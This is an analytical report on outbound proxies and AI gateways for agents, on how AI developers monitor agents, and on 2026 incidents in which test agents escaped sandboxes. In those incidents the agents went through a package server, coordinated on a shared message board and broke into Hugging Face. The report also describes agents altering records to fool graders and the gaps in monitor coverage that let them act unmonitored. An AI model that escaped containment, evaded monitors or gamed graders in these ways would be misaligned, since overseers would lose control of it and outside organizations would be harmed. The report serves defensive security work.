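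In Verizon's 2025 report, edge devices were the target in 22% of the breaches that involved exploited flaws, up from 3%, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*. Companies fully fixed 54% of the edge-device flaws, compared with 38% for all software that year, which suggests that they gave edge devices some priority. The median fix still took 32 days, during which attackers could exploit the flaw. In 43 days, the current median fix time for all software, an agent that makes 10,000 requests a day would send 430,000 requests through a vulnerable proxy.

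Verizon's analysis of more than a billion scanning records suggests the number of flaws is a large part of the problem. In every year since 2022, between 60% and 70% of known exploited flaws were still unfixed a week after detection, despite new tools and procedures. The typical company had 16 different ones to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Verizon also expects AI tools to lead to many more fixes, and advises companies to expose as little equipment as possible to the internet.

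This favors a single exit, because one proxy is easier to keep up to date than twenty. Eclypsium (2026), which sells security for network equipment, quotes JPMorganChase's security chief as saying that half of the critical flaws the bank addressed in a year were on devices at its perimeter. A company with fewer such devices could patch them within a day. But patching the only exit may mean stopping every agent, which gives the operator a reason to wait for a quiet weekend.

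### Breaches that nobody counts

All these figures describe gateways that failed. If a proxy refuses to send a stolen customer database to an unlisted site, Verizon has no breach to record. The company running the proxy may not know it avoided one, because the refusal looks much like the thousands that honest agents cause.

Suppose 1,000 companies use a gateway. Over a year, attackers break into 10 of them through it, and it prevents breaches at 40 others. The breach data would include the 10 breaches but not the 40 prevented ones, so it would not show that the companies had 30 fewer breaches than they would have had without a gateway. The data would be the same if the gateway had prevented only five breaches.

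A device's share of breaches also does not measure how risky it is. Network equipment might account for 5% of breaches because it is dangerous, or because nearly every company has some. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how many gateways are in use and for how long. To estimate the benefit, they would need to compare similar companies with and without gateways, or count refused requests that someone later confirmed as attacks. The breach figures also miss some successful break-ins because of the low visibility that Google describes. These errors bias the figures in opposite directions, so the figures are a reason to protect a gateway well but are not enough to decide whether to have one.

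### Gateways to language models

An AI gateway stands between agents and language model providers. It gives programs one address for many models, manages the accounts and tracks spending. To do this, it normally decrypts all the traffic passing through it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that such a gateway (they call it a router) holds the user's prompts, the results of tool calls, any passwords in the traffic and the model's replies as readable text. It also uses the keys to the company's model accounts. Each model call can include much of the conversation so far, so an attacker may not need to watch for long to learn what an agent has been working on.

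A gateway can alter traffic as well as read it. The harness runs the tool calls that come back through the gateway and cannot tell whether the model wrote them. Whoever controls the gateway could therefore alter a call and control the agent, with all the rights the agent has on the developer's machine. They could also run the gateway properly during an audit and abuse it later. Xie and colleagues cite a measurement study that documented real abuse by such gateways. They also tested several defences on the user's side and found that all of them could be evaded. The provider's records could expose an altered reply, but only after the agent had acted on it.

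In 2026, attackers compromised the supply chain of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI gateway. Supply-chain attacks deliver harmful code to users inside a package they have reason to trust. Late that year, Amazon reported that attackers were searching for exposed gateways. Neither event shows how often gateways fail, but the two require different defences.

Keeping a gateway off the public internet hides it from the searches but does little against a corrupted package, which the operator installs from the inside. Waiting a few days before installing new versions gives others time to discover such a package, but it also delays urgent fixes, and the patching figures show how harmful delay can be. A company can reduce this conflict by installing security fixes quickly and other updates slowly, though it then has to trust that each release is labeled correctly.

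A firewall around the gateway helps in both cases. An AI gateway needs to reach only a few model providers, so the firewall can block everything else, leaving harmful code inside the gateway with no obvious place to send the keys. A general outbound proxy is harder to confine because it must reach many sites. The package proxy through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet in 2026 was similarly trusted internally and had outside access.

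Keys for many customers are especially attractive to attackers. Verizon describes a 2025 case in which attackers obtained access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an application that connects to the Salesforce customer database, and used them to take data from the application's customers. The application had standing access to many companies' accounts, a position similar to that of an AI gateway. The share of breaches in Verizon's data that involved a supplier in some way rose from 30% to 48% in a year. This category includes flaws in purchased software, so the figures do not measure how risky hosted gateways are.

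### When the exit is closed

A gateway can also do harm by stopping. If it carries traffic to the language model as well as to tools, the agents cannot choose their next step when it fails. If a model that reviews the agents' actions depends on the same gateway, the company loses that monitoring too. Some tasks will stop halfway, for instance after an agent has placed an order but before it has recorded the confirmation.

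A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. With a thousand agents that each make 10,000 requests a day, a one-hour outage delays about 417,000 requests. When the gateway returns, the agents may all retry at once and overload it, unless the harness spreads out their retries.

Outages can be deliberate. Verizon observes that ransomware groups increasingly try to cause as much disruption as they can to pressure victims into paying. A ransomware attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 disrupted online sales and stock tracking for weeks and cost an estimated £300 million. The attack did not target an AI gateway, but it gives an idea of what a company can lose when systems that many activities depend on stop together. A single exit for all agents would be such a system.

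The longer an outage lasts, the stronger the case for letting the agents connect directly will seem. Whoever decides will see the harm the outage is doing, while a leak is only a possibility and might never be discovered. Cyberhaven's survey found many companies switching off parts of their DLP software over much smaller problems. An emergency route may also stay open because nobody remembers to close it.

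As a safer alternative, operators can set up a small reserve proxy in advance so that urgent work can continue under some control while the main proxy is down. The reserve might allow only the five or ten destinations that this work requires, check hostnames without decrypting traffic, and write to the same log. Two people would have to approve its use, and the permission would expire after a few hours. The reserve needs its own regular testing and updates, and agents that depend on the main proxy to insert their passwords would still be cut off from the services that require them.

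### Dividing the checkpoint's powers

A typical proxy enforces the rules, uses the agents' keys and writes the log. Giving these functions to separate components with separate administrators limits what an attacker gains by compromising any one of them.

| What the attacker takes over | What the attacker gains | What remains protected |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement proxy | Current traffic and the keys in use | Older log entries and the keys of idle agents |
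| Key store | The stored keys | The rules on destinations and the record of past requests |
| Log server | The records of past requests | The rules and the keys |
| An account that administers all three | Everything | Only what outsiders hold, such as copies of the log's hashes |

The last row is a realistic worry because all three components often run in the same cloud account. Giving each component its own administrator provides little separation if the cloud account's administrator, or a thief with that person's password, can overrule all three. In one set of records in Verizon's report, 37% of organizations had a cloud administrator account without multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

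Separation takes more staff time and reduces reliability. If each component is unavailable 0.1% of the time and every request needs all three, the agents lose about 130 minutes a month, compared with 43 for a single component. Small companies may not have three suitable administrators. For them, the log is probably the best function to separate first, perhaps by moving it to an outside service, because doing so gives no one else control over the agents' work.

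If the proxy receives keys that last only an hour, stolen copies soon stop working. With permanent keys, a company whose thousand agents each use three services has 3,000 keys to replace after a break-in. Verizon's data suggests that stolen passwords can remain useful for a long time. Among ransomware victims with a known password leak in the preceding year, half had one in the 95 days before the attackers named them publicly. That does not prove that the attackers used the leaked passwords to get in, but a one-hour key would have expired long before then.

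An attacker who stays inside the proxy will receive each new key, so short lifetimes help only once someone has noticed and removed the intruder. Short lifetimes also make the agents depend on another service, the key issuer. For those 3,000 keys, it would have to supply 72,000 new ones a day, and an outage of more than an hour would leave every agent without access. Some outside services offer only permanent keys.

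Keeping the core small leaves less code for attackers to exploit. A proxy can leave out dashboards, billing and support for rarely used protocols, or run them as separate programs without access to the traffic. This makes it less convenient, and rules about content still need code that can read content. The choice of programming language also matters. Of the organizations in one part of Verizon's data, 89% had known exploited flaws related to memory safety, in which a program reads or writes parts of memory that it should not. A new proxy can avoid much of this risk by using a long-established language that prevents most such errors.

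Some researchers have tried to let a proxy inspect traffic without reading all of it. Durumeric and colleagues mention two examples, mcTLS and BlindBox. mcTLS extends TLS so that the two ends of a connection decide which parts each intermediary can access. An agent's proxy might then see the address of a request but not its text. BlindBox can search encrypted traffic for signs of a leak. Both need new software at the ends of the connection, so an operator could not use them with every website an agent visits.

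### Two exits of different make

If traffic passes through two exits in sequence, the second can catch what the first misses, provided they do not share a weakness. Running the exits in parallel instead keeps the agents working when one stops. If each is down 0.1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down at once for less than three seconds a month. The operator can also patch one while the other carries the traffic, which removes the main excuse for delaying patches.

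Running two exits side by side does not make a leak less likely, because an attacker can choose the weaker one and a stolen key may work at either. The operator also has to write every rule for both systems, and any difference between the two versions is a gap. Someone should therefore send the same forbidden requests to both exits after each change.

Products with different brand names can contain the same software. Durumeric and colleagues found that eight unwanted programs sent the same opening message because they all contained the same interception kit, which failed to validate certificates. Before buying a second gateway, an operator should ask which encryption library, web parser and cloud provider it uses.

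### A proxy in attested hardware

The most ambitious response prevents the proxy's own operator from reading or changing the traffic. Xie and colleagues do this for an AI gateway with AEGIS, which runs its central part in an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. Such hardware also offers attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program the enclave is running.

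The operator first enters the program's source code and a hash of the finished program in a public append-only log. A user, or the user's coding agent, reads the code, builds the program independently and checks that the hash matches. At the start of each session, a small program beside the agent requests the enclave's attestation and sends the prompt only if the enclave is running the approved program and holds the key for that connection.

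The enclave then decrypts the prompt and forwards it unchanged to a model provider. The approved program fixes the possible destinations, so the operator can choose among them but cannot add one. Outside the enclave, the operator's ordinary software still checks who the user is, selects an account and handles billing. That software has access to the number of tokens the user consumed, but not to the contents of the prompt or reply.

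The prototype, built on Amazon's cloud, adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without an enclave adds 3.7, so the enclave accounts for 2.0. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. The delay rises to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one, but calls to real models in the tests typically took around a second. All four attacks that Xie and colleagues tried succeeded against an ordinary gateway and failed against AEGIS.

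The part that users have to trust is 851 lines of code. To test whether it is practical to audit, the researchers planted ten violations of the security rules in copies of it. OpenAI's Codex found eight, Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. This is encouraging, but the violations were planted one at a time in a very small program, and a skilled attacker would hide a flaw more carefully.

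Users still have to trust Amazon's hardware and its signatures, and researchers have broken other kinds of enclave. They also have to trust the model provider and the public certificate authorities that vouch for the provider's identity. The operator can still block requests and observe their size and timing. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that size and timing leak information, since other researchers have reconstructed parts of a model's reply from the lengths of the encrypted pieces. The provider keys also remain in the operator's ordinary software, so an attacker who breaks in there can steal them. The prototype does not encrypt the keys so that only the enclave can use them, though this is possible.

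AEGIS also neither inspects nor records the traffic it carries. That suits a customer who distrusts an outside gateway company, but not a company that wants to audit its own agents, because its auditor could see no more of the traffic than an attacker could. The enclave would have to do the checking itself, which would give users more code to verify. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the closest comparable open gateway, which also transforms requests and handles payments inside its enclave, has 10,434. Checking destinations and signing a hash of each request might add little code to AEGIS. Recognizing a customer's diagnosis in a comment would require a trained classifier inside the enclave, which nobody can verify by reading its code.

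## Reports from AI developers and their reviewers: monitoring agents at scale

The operator of an outbound proxy can judge agents only by their traffic, but a company that develops its own models can also read every tool call and the model's reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text it generates while working out what to do next. Anthropic and OpenAI both extended this monitoring in the summer of 2026, after their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Most of what outsiders know about the monitors comes from the two companies, and independent reviewers have examined only parts of the monitors.

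AI control, the research field behind much of this work, starts from the premise that oversight should hold even if the agent is working against it. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* that this is because nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system's goals match what people intended.

### What the two companies run

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) separates asynchronous monitoring, which reviews an agent's work afterwards, from blocking interventions, which stop an action before it takes effect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of that month, describes Anthropic's newest blocking measure, a classifier that watches models in testing environments for attempts to escape, aggressive probing and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool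 call before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic put a similar classifier into its riskier training environments, but had to modify it first. A model in training learns whatever earns a reward, so under an ordinary monitor it could learn to avoid detection.

Other monitors read transcripts of agents' work after the fact. Anthropic used them on its internal coding agents and has since extended them to most other internal uses of its most capable models. Its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April.

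Outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards have to commit to similar practices. By default, the test environment should have only one outside connection, to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. Testers should give the monitor the targets and actions that are in scope, because an ordinary web request doesn't show what is authorized.

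Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier monitoring missed evaluations, especially those that other organizations ran. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for measuring common behaviour but can easily miss rare behaviour. If three runs out of 10,000 contain an escape, a random 5% sample has only a 14% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.95³). Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August risk report also disclosed a case of unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

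OpenAI had a similar gap. It had long monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but paid less attention to research workloads, where its incident began, according to its August 2026 technical report on the incident. It has since extended the monitors to training and evaluations of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check the available reasoning, tool actions and longer sequences of activity for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards.

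OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August the company was still building a system to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

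Half an hour is fast for a human review, but an agent making 10,000 requests a day sends about 210 in that time. If the notice takes 30 minutes and the responders use their full 30 minutes, the agent sends about 420. At 10 bits per choice of page, as in the earlier documentation site example, that is enough to leak 16 encryption keys. The actual delay could be longer, because the clock starts when the monitor flags the activity, not when the agent acts.

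OpenAI therefore relies on network controls as well. It is limiting outbound connections to approved destinations and putting high-risk workloads behind two layers of isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. It also describes checking permitted connections for intrusions, stolen data and unusual traffic volumes. Its report mixes finished changes with work in progress, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how well the whole system works.

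### Reasoning, tool calls and network traffic

Suppose the agent in the currency task reads a web page with a hidden instruction to put an access key in its comment. Its reasoning may mention the instruction, perhaps explaining that the project's maintainers need the key. The tool call then contains the full text of the comment. If the tool server runs behind a decrypting proxy, the proxy receives the same text a moment later in a web request to the issue tracker.

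| | Reasoning | Tool calls | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Plans and motives, if the model writes them down | The operation the agent requests, with its arguments | What leaves, and where it goes |
| Earliest chance to intervene | Before the agent makes a tool call | Before the harness runs the call | Before the data leaves, but after any local damage |
| What the agent can shape | All of the text | The choice of calls and arguments | The content and timing of requests |
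| What the agent cannot easily avoid | Long written reasoning on hard tasks | Making a call when it needs a tool | Producing traffic when it sends something |

Of an agent's reasoning, actions and outputs, only the reasoning can reveal a motive directly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Reasoning also offers the earliest warning in principle, but the actual delay depends on how a company uses the monitor. A system that notifies people within 30 minutes acts much later than a classifier that blocks a tool call, even if the reasoning that revealed the problem came before the call.

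The drawback is that the agent writes everything the monitor reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and research organizations, recommended more investment in reading models' reasoning, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. For example, if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving just as badly. Anthropic tries not to base rewards on reasoning, but found in the spring of 2026 that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident. It traced the problem to configuration errors and froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix those errors.

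OpenAI's investigation found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter the record of their work to convince an automated grader that they had not cheated. The models wrote openly about this in their reasoning, which is somewhat reassuring. But OpenAI relied heavily on that reasoning to find such cases, so it could more easily have missed attempts that a model did not write about.

A tool call is harder to falsify than a stated motive, because the harness carries out what the call specifies. To post a key, an agent has to make some call that leads to the posting. But that call may only start a script, and the guardscope tests showed how much can happen without a further call. The monitor must also judge from the call's arguments whether the action is legitimate, often without knowing why the agent chose it.

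Network monitoring comes last and covers the least, since an agent that deletes a company's files sends nothing outside. An agent can also encode or reword what it sends, but if there really is only one exit, it cannot send data without leaving a record there. This record becomes more valuable if models get better at keeping their intentions out of their reasoning. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none changed the logs its graders and monitors read. This supports keeping logs out of an agent's reach, although it covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed.

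The three sources are most useful together because mismatches between them are warning signs. For example, the reasoning may describe a harmless comment while the tool call contains a key, or the proxy may record a request with no matching tool call. Comparing the records requires giving one monitor or one team access to all three, and an intruder who gained that access could see almost all of the agents' information and actions.

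### Models that are harder to monitor

UK AISI has measured how well monitoring of reasoning and actions works as models improve. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), also from the institute, drew on 25 expert interviews and set out how oversight was likely to erode without effective countermeasures. By December, the institute's researchers could test that forecast on models that developers had given them before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

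*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do this may also be able to plan a short forbidden action without leaving a trace in its written reasoning, though the test did not examine that directly.

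The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do this, the result shows what they can do, not how often they do it unprompted. In March 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, in a study of whether models can control what they write there. The December results cast some doubt on that description.

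A third experiment tested monitors that read only actions. The researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped undetected in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45), which better describes the test as a whole. The 45% figure matters more to an overseer who assumes the agent is willing to escape, as AI control researchers do. The other 55% of attempts include some that simply failed, so they can't all be credited to the monitor.

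The trend is also uneven. The newest model in the comparison, identified by the institute only as "Derwent", a code name, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, fewer than Mythos 5.2. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This suggests that containment and monitoring reinforce each other, because when an operator closes the easy routes, the remaining ones take more steps and give a monitor more chances to detect an escape. A single well-guarded exit could therefore help even if it does not stop every attempt. But the experiment used simulated sandboxes and a monitor without access to the reasoning, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often an agent would get past a company's full set of defences.

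Models that suspect they are being tested complicate all such measurements. In one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. Such a model may behave better than it would in real work, or it may take more liberties because it assumes nothing is at stake. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were monitored, so announcing a monitor can leave less reasoning for it to examine.

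Developers have also reported that their models are becoming harder to monitor. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Companies have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own products, so these admissions are more persuasive than claims that a monitor works well. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) nevertheless treats monitors as a core safeguard. The institute considers them most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it found no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

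### Reviews by METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the companies' safeguards with varying degrees of access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information, such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026).

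METR was judging what agents could have done and did not claim that such a deployment had occurred. Such a group might work entirely inside a company's own network, where its traffic would not pass through a checkpoint at the border, so the company would also need to monitor its internal computers and accounts.

According to METR's announcement, available as a repost in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish. Readers therefore cannot examine all of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

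The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had much narrower access. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. They assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend.

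The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they judged its monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

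Anthropic puts limited weight on monitoring in the hardest case, where misalignment is unknown and affects a model's behaviour everywhere. In the headings of its risk report, the company rates itself "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment, and "likely" to prevent it when the misalignment is already known or appears only in some contexts. For the hardest case, Anthropic relies more on its separate claim that this kind of misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Yet AI control researchers want safeguards to withstand exactly this kind of misalignment, a hidden and general tendency to work against overseers.

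Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company removed nothing, and that they made small improvements in response to its comments without changing any conclusions. Reviewers can find gaps in a document's argument, but they cannot establish from the document whether a monitor catches anything.

METR's exercise at OpenAI, also in October, came closer to doing that. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that METR examined how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity was monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or avoid the monitoring. METR found several weaknesses that could have let agents act unmonitored. OpenAI then announced that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not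 checked the fixes.

According to Claims Journal, METR also estimated that the monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. Coverage matters as much as the monitor's quality. If harmful activity is spread evenly across the traffic, a monitor that recognizes 90% of the harmful activity it reads would catch between 68% and 85% of the total at that coverage. The share could be lower if an agent deliberately worked where it wasn't monitored. These gaps are the monitoring equivalent of a second exit, and the simplest way to find them may be to compare the monitor's list of agents with an independent record, such as a proxy's log or the model service's count of calls.

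Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company argued that some safety evidence is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so outside experts should examine it and publish their conclusions. It also said that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

Giving reviewers deeper access does not necessarily give the public more to read. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which covered a different subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving competitors useful confidential information. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not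 discuss. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement, much as readers of a company's own report have to trust the company, though METR has less reason to favour a reassuring conclusion.

### Would a monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have caught the early activity in its incident and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into the outside company's systems. It also tested a second system, in which another model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

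These results show that the records contained detectable signs of the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that a monitor would catch the next incident. OpenAI improved its methods for recognizing this type of behaviour after studying what the agents had done, so a test on the same events may overstate how well the methods would work on other agents, which might leave different signs. The agents in the records were also not responding to the monitor, whereas a live agent might try something else after a refusal, as the experiments with adaptive attackers illustrated.

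OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught this incident too, and when harmful actions are rare, even a good detector can raise so many false alarms that the true alerts are hard to find. An operator needs to know how many ordinary runs the same settings would have flagged before treating the incident as evidence that the monitor works well.

An alert does not stop an agent unless somebody acts on it. In late June, a conventional security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about related activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its review of training environments, where people sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use. If responders act correctly on 80% of true alerts, the earlier range of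 68% to 85% falls to between 54% and 68%. OpenAI's new rule is that teams should pause the activity unless they can show an alert is false. This addresses the problem but interrupts more research.

Anthropic also searched its own past evaluations, but for a different purpose. It used automated monitors to look through transcripts of recent tests for escapes that nobody had noticed. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, although models had made use of various configuration errors. How reassuring this is depends on what share of escapes the monitors would have recognized. Anthropic could estimate that share by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the monitors find.

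The same approach would make a fairer test of live monitoring. A company could freeze the monitor's settings and let an outside team add harmless imitations of dangerous behaviour to ordinary work without warning the people on call. It could then publish the missed cases, the false alarms and the time until someone stopped each run. If the team also recorded which cases showed up in the reasoning, the tool calls and the network traffic, the company would learn how much each monitoring point adds to the other two.

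## Case reports: the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI got out through a service that fetched software for them and broke into another company's systems. The service was a permitted exit, and it did not stop agents that were trying to get past it. Anthropic disclosed several cases in the same year in which its agents also acted on outside systems without permission. In the most serious of them, the environment was open, although everyone believed it was sealed.

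### A package service as the permitted route

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents could use the network only to install software packages, through an internal package server called Artifactory, made by JFrog. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers that normally stop them from carrying out attacks.

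This was a mediated exit, although it was meant to supply packages, not to police agents. Some other research workloads had a second exit, a web cache that let them read internet pages under central rules. OpenAI's technical report gives the following dates, in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known unexpected file to Artifactory |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there for other agents |
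| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an evaluation, which continues |
| 4 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' traffic |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
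| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own models |

The early events came from tasks that agents couldn't complete. On 8 May, a training task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open. After long reasoning, it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and replied, and they came to use Artifactory as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files.

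ExploitGym added to the pressure. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

On 26 May, agents got past the controls on both exits. Some exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Others, in an unrelated workload, went through the web cache to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. There they created a repository, using access tokens that the platform's users had left exposed, and then set up a relay for further requests. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this second group's activity to the July break-in. A rule that allowed only methods meant for reading, like the one in Codex's limited mode, would probably have refused the requests that created the repository.

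### A repair that lasted two days

After the alert of 27 June, responders found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a base for exploring the network, and let the evaluation continue. Responders discovered that agents had administrator rights over Artifactory only after it failed a week later.

OpenAI then rebuilt Artifactory. It removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the functions with the known flaw and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. The new version came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed later that day. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the new version came online, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page.

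On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's firewall blocked the connection, but it made an exception for Artifactory. The agent then got out through Artifactory, using a flaw that OpenAI had not known about.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrative access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. An agent also used Artifactory to bring a private 731-megabyte file back into OpenAI's environment.

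Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off access. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI reported unusual account activity involving Artifactory. Responders searched an outside account that the agents had used for storage and found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them, and that the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory had come up in its investigation. By then 55 days had passed since the first outside access, and the link depended on comparing the two companies' records.

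### Faults in the design

When many agents share a login, the log may show that a file was written but not which agent wrote it. The operator also can't withdraw one agent's access without cutting off the others. A separate token for each run, like those V7's proxy uses, avoids both problems. OpenAI removed the shared login, but the rebuilt Artifactory still issued access tokens to anonymous users.

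Agents got around much of the isolation between their sandboxes by writing to shared storage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board that they set up after the rebuild. They needed only the permissions for installing packages to write on this board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once one agent found a working credential or flaw, all the others could use it.

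Read-only access might not have been enough either. A shared cache changes with every request, and some agents first realized that others were running in parallel from the packages the others had fetched. A separate cache for each run would remove this signal, but Artifactory would then have to fetch the same packages many times.

Artifactory could also contact far more of the internet than it needed to. A firewall that limited it to package registries would have blocked the bug-tracking page that agents reached on 8 July. But it might not have stopped everything, because many registries accept uploads from the public. From 9 to 13 July, the agents kept credentials and tools in a stranger's account on an outside service for storing software. If Artifactory needed that service for legitimate downloads, the firewall would have had to allow it.

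The package service was also a poor match for Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. It handles many package formats, each with its own code, and agents found at least three previously unknown flaws in it. An operator can't fix such flaws by writing better rules about destinations.

Because many workloads relied on the same service, a single compromise could have spread among them. Agents replaced a trusted item in Artifactory's cache with their own version, and any workload that fetched the item could have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload did so. Sharing the service also meant that when the agents' heavy use made it fail on 4 July, everyone who depended on it lost access.

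Finally, several people at OpenAI knew part of what was happening, but nobody put the parts together. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May, and responders came across the board again in late June. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant it was. The three alerts in OpenAI's account concerned scanning inside the network, a failed service and unusual account activity. None was about outgoing data, which one would expect an exit's log to show.

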